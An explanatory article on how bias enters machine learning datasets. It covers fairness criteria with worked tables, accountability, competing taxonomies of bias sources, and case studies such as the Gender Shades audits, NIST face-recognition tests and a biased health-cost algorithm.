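# Bias in machine learning training datasets: its sources, its remedies and who answers for it

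## What makes a training dataset biased, and what is accountability for it?

Machine learning builds software from examples instead of hand-written rules. To sort loan applications, for example, a bank can collect several thousand past loans, note which borrowers repaid, and use an algorithm to find the pattern that links applications to outcomes. These records are the training dataset. The algorithm produces a model, a function that takes a new application and returns a prediction. Lenders, employers and courts use such models in decisions about people, and systems that translate or write text are built similarly on a much larger scale. Faults in the examples carry over into the model, and some harm one group of people more than another. A dataset with such faults is usually called biased, though the term covers several different things.

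### How a model learns from examples

Each example in a labelled dataset consists of features and a label. The features are the information that will be available about a new case at the time of prediction, such as income, credit history and the amount requested. The label is the recorded outcome, here "repaid" or "defaulted". In the notation of *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, the data are pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), and supervised learning turns them into a rule that predicts y from x. Typically the algorithm first fits a score r(x), an estimate of the probability that y = 1 for someone with features x. One old method, least squares, picks the r that minimises the sum of (r(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² over all the examples. Then someone chooses a threshold, and the system accepts everyone whose score is above it. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the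 best threshold on the true probability is 1/2, which gives the fewest errors. A lender that loses more on a default than it earns on a good loan would set the threshold higher.

That sum does not distinguish good reasons from bad ones, so any regularity that reduces the error is included in the score. The same textbook's *Introduction* gives the examples that smoking is associated with cancer and that girls like pink while boys like blue. The first is knowledge that a developer wants to extract, and the second is a stereotype. An algorithm learns both in the same way because the difference between them depends on social norms and moral judgement, which are not in the data.

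Some of the resulting patterns are real but can still cause harm when used to make decisions. An early medical system learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk from pneumonia. The pattern was in the records, probably because asthmatic patients were more likely to receive in-patient care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit would have denied them the care that lowered their risk. Machine translation systems can likewise learn to associate jobs with genders without a programmer writing a rule to that effect. Turkish pronouns carry no gender, so a system translating a Turkish sentence about someone's job into English has to choose "he" or "she". In an experiment with dozens of occupation words, the real proportion of women in the occupation and the English habit of writing "he" when the person's gender is unknown together predicted the choice almost perfectly.

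Deleting a sensitive column, such as sex or race, seldom helps, because many ordinary features correlate slightly with it and a model can combine them. *Classification* gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which in the United States had a small correlation with being female. One such feature reveals little, but a whole browsing history contains enough of them to guess gender fairly accurately. A model trained without the column can therefore end up computing essentially the same function as one trained with it.

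### One word, several meanings

In statistics, bias is a consistent error in one direction, measured as the expected value of an estimate minus the true value. If a shop's delivery estimates were three hours too early on average, they would be biased by three hours, but people wouldn't normally call them unjust. In everyday and legal talk, bias means unfair treatment of people because of the group they belong to. In machine learning, bias has a third meaning, the assumptions a learning algorithm brings to the data. An algorithm needs these assumptions because any finite set of examples fits infinitely many rules that disagree about the next case, and a learner with no preference among those rules would have to treat every future outcome as equally likely. Dietterich and Kong made this point in 1995, and Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026) quote it in *Navigating the muddy waters of bias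 in artificial intelligence research*.

Their own aim was to find out how much researchers differ in what they mean by "bias". They searched research databases and conference proceedings for papers with the word in the title, abstract or keywords, got 16,464 hits, and narrowed these to 6,520 papers on AI published after 2000. They then sorted the abstracts into 39 topics with a topic model, which finds sets of words that tend to appear together. They kept the 24 topics that were stable when they reran the model, dropped six of these as incoherent or irrelevant, and grouped the remaining 18 under four themes: bias in the learning process (five topics), in particular applications such as medicine or security (six), in data (four), and as a social and ethical problem (three).

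Jarrahi and colleagues found two broad conceptions of bias. In the technical conception, bias is a persistent departure from accuracy that should be measured and reduced. In what they call the sociotechnical conception, it is a departure from equal or fair outcomes for social groups, and it arises from institutions as much as from code. Some technical papers treat bias as something to tune for better performance rather than as a defect.

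Ideas about bias do vary, but the study probably overstates the disagreement, because a search for the word "bias" also finds uses unrelated to discrimination. In a neural network, a "bias" is one of the adjustable numbers set by training, and in magnetic resonance imaging a "bias field" is a smooth distortion of the image. Even the "data bias" theme includes a topic on search algorithms deliberately designed to favour promising solutions, which has little to do with datasets. Jarrahi and colleagues concede that some topics may reflect features of the literature other than ideas about bias. The split between the technical and sociotechnical conceptions is the more useful finding, because it changes what people do. A team whose predictions match the records can stop there under the technical conception, but under the sociotechnical one it still has to ask whether the records are a fit basis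 for the decision.

ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), a technical report numbered TR 24027 from two international standards bodies, is the closest thing to an official vocabulary. It defines bias as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups in comparison to others", where treatment includes perception, observation, representation, prediction and decision. The definition is deliberately neutral, since a classifier that treated every input alike would have to give them all the same label. The report uses "fair" and "unfair" only for a system's effects, and declines to define fairness because it varies too much with culture and context. In one of its examples, a university that hires mostly people with the relevant qualifications is biased but can be fair, provided the test of qualification does not itself discriminate. In another,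 a policy of rejecting every candidate is unbiased but unfair to those who are qualified.

ISO/IEC define data bias, the narrower term for bias in datasets, as properties of the data that, if unaddressed, lead to systems that perform better or worse for different groups. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) apply this definition to the text behind language models and distinguish it from model bias, the skew in what the finished model produces. They also criticize many papers on language technology for defining bias inconsistently or not at all.

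Under the ISO/IEC definition, whether data is biased depends on how it is used. One hospital's records may work well for its own patients but badly for a town where people are much older. The definition also covers samples that miss people, labels that mismeasure them and accurate records of an unjust world, since each can produce the effect it describes. It does not specify what "better or worse" means, which depends on the kind of harm at issue.

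### Harms of allocation and harms of representation

A harm of allocation occurs when a system unfairly denies some people an opportunity or resource, such as a loan, an interview or release on bail. A harm of representation lies in how a system depicts people. ISO/IEC's list of unfair effects divides roughly the same way, into unfair allocation and a group made up of stereotyping, denigration and erasure, though ISO/IEC do not use this pair of terms. The list also includes poor quality of service, which does not fit neatly into either category. A voice assistant that fails to recognise people with speech impairments does not directly deny them a loan or job, but it does give them a worse product.

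Amazon's delivery service is an example of a harm of allocation. *Introduction* recounts a 2016 investigation into its free same-day service. In many US cities, a Black resident's chance of living in a neighbourhood that had the service was less than half that of a white resident. Amazon replied that it had chosen the neighbourhoods based on cost and efficiency, and that race was not an explicit factor. Outsiders do not know how far machine learning was involved. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney documented a harm of representation when she found that Google searches for Black-sounding names were much more likely to bring up advertisements for arrest records than searches for white-sounding names. Such an advertisement does not immediately deny the person anything, but an employer who looks up an applicant may see it, and the harm of representation can then turn into one of allocation.

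The distinction matters for measurement because an auditor can count allocation decisions, such as accepted and rejected applications, by group. A paragraph that demeans a religion involves no such decisions, so research on text needs other measures. Görge and colleagues, for instance, look for explicit stereotypes in individual sentences and separately compare how often each group appears across the whole collection.

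### Three ways to call a selection fair

Researchers have defined several testable criteria for fairness in yes-or-no decisions. Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires the rate of favourable decisions, P(selected), to be the same in every group. Equal opportunity requires qualified people to have the same chance of acceptance, P(selected | qualified), in every group. Predictive parity requires the share of favourable decisions that are correct, P(qualified | selected), to be the same in every group.

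Suppose an employer uses a model to select from two groups of 100 applicants each. In group A, 50 applicants are qualified, and the model selects 40 of them and 10 unqualified applicants. In group B, 20 are qualified, and the model selects 16 of them and 4 unqualified applicants.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate: selected, out of all applicants | 50/100 = 50% | 20/100 = 20% | Demographic parity: fails |
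| True positive rate: selected, out of the qualified | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% | Equal opportunity: holds |
| False positive rate: selected, out of the unqualified | 10/50 = 20% | 4/80 = 5% | Equalized odds (with the row above): fails |
| Precision: qualified, out of the selected | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% | Predictive parity: holds |

The model is fair by two standards. Qualified applicants have the same four-in-five chance of selection in either group, and selected applicants are equally likely to be qualified. Yet the model selects applicants from group B at two-fifths the rate of group A, well under the four-fifths that Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, cites as a common threshold for auditors. The model also fails equalized odds, which Ferrara describes and which is stricter than equal opportunity because it requires equal false positive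 rates as well. An unqualified applicant has a one-in-five chance of selection in group A, but only one in twenty in group B.

Making the selection rates equal would break at least one of the other two criteria. If the employer took 50 people from group B, at most 20 of them could be qualified, so precision for that group would fall to 40% or lower. If it took only 20 people from group A, it could select at most 40% of that group's 50 qualified applicants. Whenever groups differ in their share of qualified members, no rule that selects any qualified people can satisfy all three criteria.

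Lecture slides from the University of Toronto note the objection that demographic parity ignores any real correlation between group and outcome. If group B truly has fewer qualified applicants, equal rates mean passing over better candidates. The case for demographic parity is strongest when the word "qualified" is itself in doubt. The label may come from managers who underrated group B, in which case the 80% is calculated over the wrong people. Or the label may be accurate and group B may have had worse schools, in which case the employer satisfies equal opportunity but passes on the earlier disadvantage in full. The table would look the same in either case, so choosing a criterion means taking a view on where the labels came from and what the employer owes to the people they describe.

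### Who has to answer, and to whom

People decided what "qualified" would mean in that dataset and whose records went into it. Accountability concerns whether they have to answer for those choices. Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht, called this notoriously loose term "a dustbin filled with good intentions" before offering the narrow definition that much of the writing on algorithms has since borrowed. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he defines accountability as a relationship between two parties, an actor and a forum. The actor must explain its conduct and justify it, the forum can question the actor and judge what it did, and the actor may face consequences.

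In the hiring example, the actor might be the firm that compiled the data, and the forum might be a court, a regulator or a works council. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which applies the definition to machine learning, adds that a person harmed through blameworthy action almost always belongs in the forum, so rejected applicants also have a claim to an explanation. The conduct in question is how the firm chose its sample and labels. Consequences can range from a fine to bad publicity, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, may expose a failure and leave enforcement to parliament.

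Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include the threat of consequences or whether reporting and debate are enough. Bovens includes it, arguing that the possibility of sanctions separates being held to account from volunteering information. On this view, a company that publishes a frank description of its dataset has been transparent, which is useful to a forum, but it is not yet accountable to anyone. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, restates the relation as five elements (actor, forum, standards, process and implications) and holds that it exists only when all five are present. Making standards a separate element is sensible but awkward for datasets, because a forum judging the hiring model must first decide which of the conflicting fairness criteria to use.

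Accountability is particularly difficult for datasets because it is hard to identify who is responsible for them. *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes teams without clear responsibilities, data from third parties or "from the wild", and labellers who cannot be identified. Poor documentation adds to the difficulty, since even someone willing to answer for a dataset may no longer be able to explain why the data look as they do.

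## Where does bias enter a dataset?

Bias can enter at any step, from choosing a population, drawing a sample and deciding what to record to building, testing and using a model. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, name seven sources of harm and assign each to a step. They object to the phrase "the data is biased" because it treats data as a fixed object, separate from the process that produced it. Several later classifications borrow their definitions.

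An invented dataset can show how the seven differ. Suppose a bank wants to predict defaults from the records of 10,000 past loans, 9,000 to men and 1,000 to women. Each record lists the borrower's income, debts and any employment gap of a year or more, and is labelled "repaid" or "defaulted". The bank knows each borrower's sex but leaves it out of the features.

### Sources in the training data

Historical bias arises when the records are accurate and the sample is sound, but a model trained on them does harm because of the world they describe. In the bank's region, employers have long paid women less than men for the same work. Checking the incomes in the file against payslips would reveal no error, because the problem is the pay itself. A smaller income leaves less to cover a broken boiler, and 15% of the women failed to repay, against 10% of the men. The model correctly learns that low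 income predicts default, and so turns down more women.

People can disagree about whether an accurate record needs correcting. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, an earlier version of their scheme, Suresh and Guttag (2019) gave the example of an image search for "CEO". Women ran 5% of the Fortune 500 companies in 2018, and Suresh and Guttag wanted the people affected to have a say in whether the results should match that figure.

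Representation bias occurs when the sample under-represents part of the population and the model then works less well for that part. The bank used to lend mainly through farm machinery dealers, whose customers were men, so only a tenth of its records are for women. It now lends online, and half its applicants are women.

Bias can enter a dataset when the population someone chose to sample differs from the population on which the model will be used. The sampling can also be uneven. A bank knows whether people repaid only if it lent them money, so its loan data has no outcomes for anyone it refused. Even a perfect sample can include too few people from a group. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a medical dataset of adults aged 18 to 40, in which pregnant people might make up 5%. However carefully the researchers draw the sample, the model has less data to learn from about pregnant people.

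People from groups with few records in a dataset can be refused a loan even when the model classes their application as "approve". Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020) point out in *Bias in Machine Learning* that a bank may reject such an application if the model's confidence falls below some threshold. Fewer records normally make predictions less certain, so a cautious threshold works against under-represented groups.

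Measurement bias enters when people choose, collect or compute the features and labels. Many of these are proxies. The bank cannot observe creditworthiness, so it uses default instead, which it records whenever a branch manager passes a late account to debt collectors. The managers gave men they knew another month to pay but sent women's accounts to collectors at once. As a result, 50 women who later repaid in full are labelled "defaulted". The file shows 200 defaults among the 1,000 women, or 20%, when the true number is 150.

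Half of the ten-point gap between women and men in the file therefore comes from unequal pay and half from the managers. Adding more records would not remove the managers' half. If the bank had lent to 9,000 women under the same managers, the file would show 1,800 defaults among them, including 450 false ones.

Measurement bias can arise when the method of measurement differs between groups. It also arises when a proxy is too crude, such as a grade average used to represent a student's success, or is less accurate for some people. For instance, if doctors miss a condition more often in one group, a diagnosis is a less accurate proxy for having the condition in that group.

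### Sources that come later

The other four sources can cause harm even if the training data has no flaws. Two of them, aggregation and learning bias, arise while developers build the model.

Aggregation bias arises when a single model serves groups for whom the same feature means different things. Suppose most men with an employment gap had lost a job, while most women with one had taken parental leave. Of 900 men with a gap, 270 defaulted, or 30%. The 300 women with a gap had 60 recorded defaults, or 20%, the same rate as other women. Leaving other features aside, a model that does not distinguish men from women gives everyone with a gap a risk of 27.5% (330 defaults among 1,200 people). If the bank rejects anyone above 25%, it rejects all 300 women because of a pattern among the men. Adding women would not correct the estimate, because even with 900 of them it would be 25%, too high for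 the women and too low for the men.

Pooling data from different groups can even reverse a pattern that holds within each group. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical nutrition study in which people who eat more pasta have a higher body mass index overall, but a lower one among athletes, among moderately active people and among people who don't exercise.

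Learning bias arises when a choice about training widens a difference in performance. Say the bank adds a column with the reason for each gap, and a large model uses it well. The bank then shrinks the model to make it cheaper to run. The smaller model can hold fewer patterns and loses the one that matters mainly to 300 women, 3% of the file. The records are unchanged, but the women's estimated risk goes back up to 27.5%. Suresh and Guttag cite experiments in which compressing models did this kind of damage to under-represented examples, as did differential privacy, a training technique that limits how much the model can reveal about any one person's record.

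Evaluation bias occurs when the test data does not represent the population on which people will use the model. The bank tests its model on 2,000 more loans from the same years, 1,800 to men and 200 to women. The model is correct for 90% of the men and 70% of the women, which gives an overall accuracy of 88%. Among the online applicants, half of them women, the same rates would give 80%. The test loans also carry the managers' labels, so predictions that reproduce the managers' habits count as correct. Evaluation bias can spread beyond one firm when many developers compare their models on the same public benchmark, because they all favour models that do well on the people in it.

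Deployment bias arises when people use a model differently from how its developers intended. The bank meant the score to pick out applications for a loan officer, who would ring the applicant and ask about the gap, but busy branches start to treat a high score as a refusal. Similarly, courts have used scores designed to predict reoffending when setting the length of sentences.

### Other ways to sort the sources

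*Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, presents a much older scheme with only three categories. Preexisting bias comes from society and its institutions, technical bias comes from the design and limits of the system, and emergent bias appears in use. The scheme covers software of every kind and has no separate categories for samples and labels. Its most useful category here is emergent bias, which Mehrabi and colleagues trace to changes in population, values or knowledge after the design is complete. If a new law led many fathers to take a year's leave, the bank's figures for men with gaps would become misleading, even though they were compiled correctly. Suresh and Guttag would count this as representation bias, because their definition includes samples that have gone out of date.

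Mehrabi and colleagues list 23 types of bias, several of them from the 2019 version of the seven-source scheme, and place them on a loop. Data shapes an algorithm, the algorithm's output influences users, and the users' behaviour becomes new data. At the bank, women whom the model rejects never get a chance to repay, so the next file contains even fewer of them. The seven-source scheme has no category for this feedback, though Suresh and Guttag describe the whole process as cyclic. The list mixes different kinds of problem, placing funding bias, the slanting of results to please a sponsor, alongside historical bias. Gavali and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Level Bias Taxonomy for Historical Image Retrieval*, adopt the loop for photographic archives but find that it offers little on missing metadata, degraded images or descriptions by colonial-era archivists.

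Hellström and colleagues sort the sources of bias into three groups that follow the pipeline: a biased world, data generation, and learning. They use "model bias" only for unequal results at the end. This distinction makes sense because a bias earlier in the pipeline may leave the results unchanged or even improve them. They also name two sources that are easy to overlook. Specification bias lies in the choice of what to predict and from which features, and inherited bias enters when a feature is the output of another biased model. A bank could inherit bias this way if it uses credit scores bought from an outside firm as a feature.

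*A survey on bias in machine learning research* (Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski, 2023) lists over forty possible sources of bias in six stages of a project, from the literature review to the publication of results. Its detail is most valuable on data collection, where it covers faulty instruments and careless handling of files. In one breast-cancer project, a misaligned part of the X-ray machine had left bright pixels near the edges of some images, all of them from cancer patients. The pixels revealed the diagnosis, which raised the model's accuracy by about 7 percentage points.

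Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski's definition of bias is harder to accept. They treat bias as systematic error and hold that real, well-established differences between groups are not bias, however unfair. By that standard, the lower incomes of the bank's women borrowers would not count as bias. Yet they include historical bias under data collection when they fit an earlier list of sources into their own stages, and historical bias can occur without any error.

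*Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies bias by its origin instead of its place in the pipeline. Systemic bias comes from the practices of institutions, statistical and computational bias from unrepresentative samples and processing errors, and human bias from the way people think. Suppose few blind people apply to the bank because its online form does not work with a screen reader. A developer looking only at the file would see representation bias, while the systemic category also covers the design of the bank's services. Schwartz and colleagues also consider whether a task needs AI at all, whereas most pipelines start from the assumption that it does. But their categories are coarse, because representation, measurement and evaluation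 bias are all "statistical", although the bank would need a different remedy for each.

The newest scheme, in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026), covers systems that look things up, remember and act. It assigns each source of bias to a layer of such a system and pairs it with a control. It also adds two sources that need not involve a training dataset. Retrieval bias arises when a system answers from whatever its search ranks highly, often recent documents in a major language. Memory bias arises when an AI agent stores a guess, for example that a customer probably has a low income, and treats it as a fact in every later conversation.

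The book presents these as nine sources, seven from Suresh and Guttag and two new, but its table has ten rows. The table adds labelling and feedback bias and drops evaluation bias, so the bank's misleadingly high 88% fits none of its rows. Retrieval bias is less new than Darapaneni and colleagues suggest, since Mehrabi and colleagues had already listed popularity and ranking bias in search engines.

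### One fault, two categories

Suppose the bank wanted to know who deserves a loan and had trained its model on its own past decisions, labelled "approved" or "refused". Hellström and colleagues class prejudice in such labels as historical bias. If the bank instead paid people to label the same applications by hand, Hellström and colleagues would call the same prejudice annotator bias, which they put under data generation. For Suresh and Guttag, human decisions used as labels typically stand in for something nobody has measured, so both cases would be measurement bias.

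How to classify the bias depends on what one takes the label "refused" to describe. The label is accurate as a record of the bank's decision, in which case the injustice lies in the decision, but it is often wrong as a record of who would have failed to repay.

Arrest data raises a similar problem. Suresh and Guttag call an arrest a mismeasured proxy for a crime, because police patrol minority communities more heavily. Hellström and colleagues instead use arrests as an example of sampling bias, as do Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski. The disagreement seems to depend on what a row in the dataset represents. Crimes that police never discovered are missing rows that skew the sample if each row is a crime, but they are wrong labels if each row is a person.

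Suresh and Guttag accept that their categories can overlap. One reason is that the definitions rest on different kinds of judgement. Calling something historical bias is a moral judgement about the world, while calling it measurement bias is a judgement about how well a column records what it is supposed to, and the same column can have both problems.

Sources of bias can also occur together and still be clearly distinguishable. Commercial face-analysis systems performed far worse on dark-skinned women, and in 2019 Suresh and Guttag identified representation bias in the training data as the likely cause. The common benchmarks also contained few dark-skinned women, so developers did not notice the poor performance.

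### From the source to a remedy

The main argument for identifying the source of a bias is that the wrong remedy wastes effort. Suresh and Guttag imagine a researcher whose heart-attack detector misses too many cases in women. She adds more records of women, and the detector improves. A colleague whose hiring model underrates women also adds more data on women, but his model doesn't improve because his labels are ratings by people who underrated women, and more ratings from the same source have the same bias.

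They generalise this by writing the pipeline as a chain of functions. A remedy can work only if it changes the function that introduces the bias or corrects for that bias later in the chain.

| Part of the pipeline | Source of harm | Changes that could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| The real quantities, X and Y | Historical bias | Deliberately over- or under-sampling some cases |
| s, which draws the sample | Representation bias | Redefining the population or sampling it differently |
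| r and t, which turn real quantities into features and labels | Measurement bias | Better measurement or labelling |
| f, the learned function | Aggregation bias | A model that allows for group differences, or transformed features |
| The training of f | Learning bias | A different objective or training method |
| k, which computes the test results, and the test data | Evaluation bias | Results for each subgroup, more representative tests |
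| h, which turns a prediction into a decision | Deployment bias | Interfaces that show uncertainty and explain how to use a prediction |

Knowing where bias entered a dataset rules remedies out more reliably than it picks one. Suresh and Guttag decline to offer a checklist because they do not want to imply that a general set of solutions exists. Darapaneni and colleagues do supply a control for every source, and their treatment of Amazon's résumé-rating tool shows the risk of doing so. The tool learned from ten years of the company's own hiring and marked women down. They class the case as historical bias because, they say, "the data was accurate", and conclude that no data-quality programme could correct it. That leaves re-weighting the examples, constraining the model's outputs or having trained people review them.

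But Amazon's labels came from human decisions, like those in the imagined hiring model. Someone who classed the problem as measurement bias would first look for a better label, such as how well people did once hired. That label would have its own flaws and would exist only for the people Amazon hired, but a team that classed the problem as historical bias might never look for a better label at all.

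The right remedy also depends on what the model is for. Hellström and colleagues observe that a model built to predict whether a bank will approve an application should reproduce the bank's prejudices, because it would predict badly without them. A model that advises the bank on which applications to approve should not reproduce those prejudices.

The case for the seven-source framework rests on examples like the heart-attack detector, not on a trial of whether teams that use it choose better remedies. In these examples the author already knows the source of the bias, whereas the bank has only a file in which 20% of women and 10% of men defaulted. Unequal pay alone, the managers alone or any mixture of the two could have produced that file. To discover that 50 of the women's defaults are false, someone has to check the payment records. Correcting those labels would lower the women's rate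 to 15%, and the bank would then have to decide how much of the cost of unequal pay it is willing to bear as a lender.

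## How do samples and labels turn into unfair predictions?

A developer who has only the data file often cannot see what is wrong with it, as with the bank's false defaults. In the best-documented real cases, someone had information that the file lacked: a more balanced set of test photographs, a hospital's clinical records, or the text of the program.

### Too few examples of some faces

As with the bank's model, good overall accuracy can hide poor results for a small group. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) looked for this in three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++), that labelled photographed faces as male or female. Two common test sets were of little use because 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in the other had lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African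 and three Nordic countries and graded their skin tone on a scale that dermatologists use.

In 2017 all three products did worst on dark-skinned women, with error rates between 20.8% and 34.7%, compared with at most 0.8% for light-skinned men. The older test sets would have largely hidden this gap. Dark-skinned women made up only 4.4% of one of them, so even a 34.7% error rate for them would have added only about 1.5 percentage points to the overall error rate.

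Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named.

| Company | Error on dark-skinned women, 2017 | Error on dark-skinned women, 2018 | Error on light-skinned men, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
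| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |

The companies named in the first study all improved a lot within about a year, while the two companies tested for the first time had error rates much like those of 2017. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 report from a US science-policy group, credits Microsoft's improvement to balancing its datasets. Balancing probably explains most of the improvement, but Microsoft said at the time that it had also improved the classifier, so the effect of the data can't be isolated. The second test also reused the photographs from the first, so a company could have tuned its product to them. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire the gender feature.

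Face recognition, which decides whether two photographs show the same person, is a different task from guessing someone's sex. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests recognition software that companies submit. Its 2019 study covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*. NIST found that false positives, where the software matches two different people, often varied between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. False negatives, where it misses a true match, varied much less.

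Having few faces from a group in the training data can produce such a gap. The software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score is above a threshold. With few examples from a group, it may not learn the features that distinguish people within that group, so it gives two strangers from the group a higher score than two strangers from elsewhere. More of those pairs are then wrongly matched. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a web page last updated in March 2025, lists under-representation in the training data as one possible cause of such shifts in scores, which occur even with good photographs.

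Accuracy has improved greatly since 2019, but the gaps between groups remain. In the March 2025 results, the best-performing system's false positive rate was 358 times as high for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 (roughly one comparison in 50 against one in 15,000). Across the ten best systems, the rate was on average about 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as high for women as for men.

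In *Face Recognition*, a NIST talk from June, Grother (2026) calculated how such differences affect the results when police or a shop search a whole gallery of faces. Suppose a gallery holds 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. Two different people from the smaller group are falsely matched once in 100,000 comparisons, two from the larger group once in 10 million, and people from different groups are never matched. A search for someone from the smaller group who isn't in the gallery would then produce 20,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.2 false matches on average, or 200 per thousand searches. The same search for someone from the larger group would produce 0.008, or 8 per thousand searches.

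Grother measured a gap of similar size in one algorithm, which falsely matched East Asian women at a rate of 1 in 16 and Eastern European men at about 1 in 1,300. His slide labels these as different kinds of error rate, though it marks both on a chart of gallery searches. He reported that false match rates still varied by demographic group for most of the algorithms companies had submitted.

The size of the gaps is less certain than their existence. The Federation of American Scientists warns that there is little test data for the narrowest groups, that a ratio of two noisy estimates is noisier than either one, and that cameras and record-keeping differ between countries. The chief scientist of one face recognition company told the Federation that it sees a factor of about 1.5 between racial groups in practice.

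Companies keep their training data private, so it is also unclear how much of the remaining gap comes from thin coverage. A 2011 study offers some evidence that coverage matters. Western algorithms did better on Caucasian faces and East Asian algorithms on East Asian faces, as one would expect if each had trained mostly on local photographs. Developers also seem able to narrow the gaps. Of eight companies that had submitted at least four versions of their software, three (Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One) reduced the differences by region, sex and age, while SenseTime's widened.

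### Health costs in place of health needs

In the best-known case of a bad proxy, more examples would not have helped. Many US health systems give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and use software to choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used commercial algorithm. They had its inputs, its scores and the quantity it predicted, which outsiders rarely see together, as well as medical records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

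The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs in the next. The hospital automatically identified anyone above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider enrolling patients above the 55th.

Black and white patients with the same score went on to have almost the same costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and kidney disease.

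Both findings can be true because the health system spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of cover does not explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues point to difficulty getting to a clinic or taking time off work, distrust of doctors, and discrimination by them. Black patients also had less spent on specialists and inpatient surgery, and more on emergency visits and dialysis. A model that predicted these costs perfectly would still underestimate how ill Black patients were.

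Obermeyer and colleagues simulated swaps at the 97th percentile threshold to estimate how many places were affected. They replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. A new label would probably not achieve the full increase, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year in question, which a model has to predict.

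A more realistic test changed only the label. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on two-thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the rest. The first predicted total costs, the second avoidable costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third how many chronic conditions would flare up. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% of scores from the total-cost model and 26.7% from the chronic-condition model. The chronic-condition model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Those in its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, against 16.5% for the total-cost model. That might matter to a hospital that runs the programme mainly to save money, but these programmes also exist to improve care.

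Doctors' judgement corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 26.9%.

Obermeyer and colleagues took their results to the manufacturer, which found the same bias in its own data on about 3.7 million patients. Together they tested a label that combined health and cost on existing records, and it reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. The test did not measure how many more Black patients later got into such programmes.

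### When the records miss part of one group

Obermeyer and colleagues had patients' medical records, so they could compare the label with patients' health, but most developers have only the label. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, and 300 in each group need help. Doctors record every case in group A but only 60% of those in group B, perhaps because its members live further from a clinic. The rate of need in the labels is therefore 30% for group A and 18% for group B.

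Now suppose a model fits these labels perfectly, so that it selects everyone with a recorded need and nobody else.

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Selected, out of everyone | 300/1,000 = 30% | 180/1,000 = 18% |
| Selected, out of those with a recorded need | 300/300 = 100% | 180/180 = 100% |
| Selected, out of those with no recorded need | 0/700 = 0% | 0/820 = 0% |
| Selected, out of those who really need help | 300/300 = 100% | 180/300 = 60% |

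The model misses 120 people in group B, 40% of those who need help. But the developer can't see the last row, and so finds no errors in either group. Measured against the labels, the model satisfies equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity. It fails demographic parity, but anyone who trusts the labels will conclude that group B needs less help.

Another model that found all 300 people in group B who need help would look worse, because 120 of them would count as false positives under these labels. Its measured precision for group B would fall from 100% to 60%, and its false positive rate would rise from zero to 120/820, or about 15%. A developer who chose between the two models by their test results would therefore pick the first, which misses 120 people who need help.

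To fit the labels perfectly, the model would need features that reveal whose need went unrecorded, such as the number of clinic visits. Real models usually estimate probabilities, and these can go wrong even if doctors miss cases at random. For someone in group B with features x,

P(recorded need | x) = 0.6 × P(need | x).

A model that can tell the groups apart will learn to give people in group B scores that are 0.6 times their true probability of need. If it selects everyone with a score of at least 1/2, people in group A get help when their true probability of need is at least 50%, while people in group B get help only when theirs is at least 0.5/0.6, or about 83%. The harm depends on how uncertain the cases are. If the features identified need with certainty, everyone in group B who needed help would score 0.6 and still get it.

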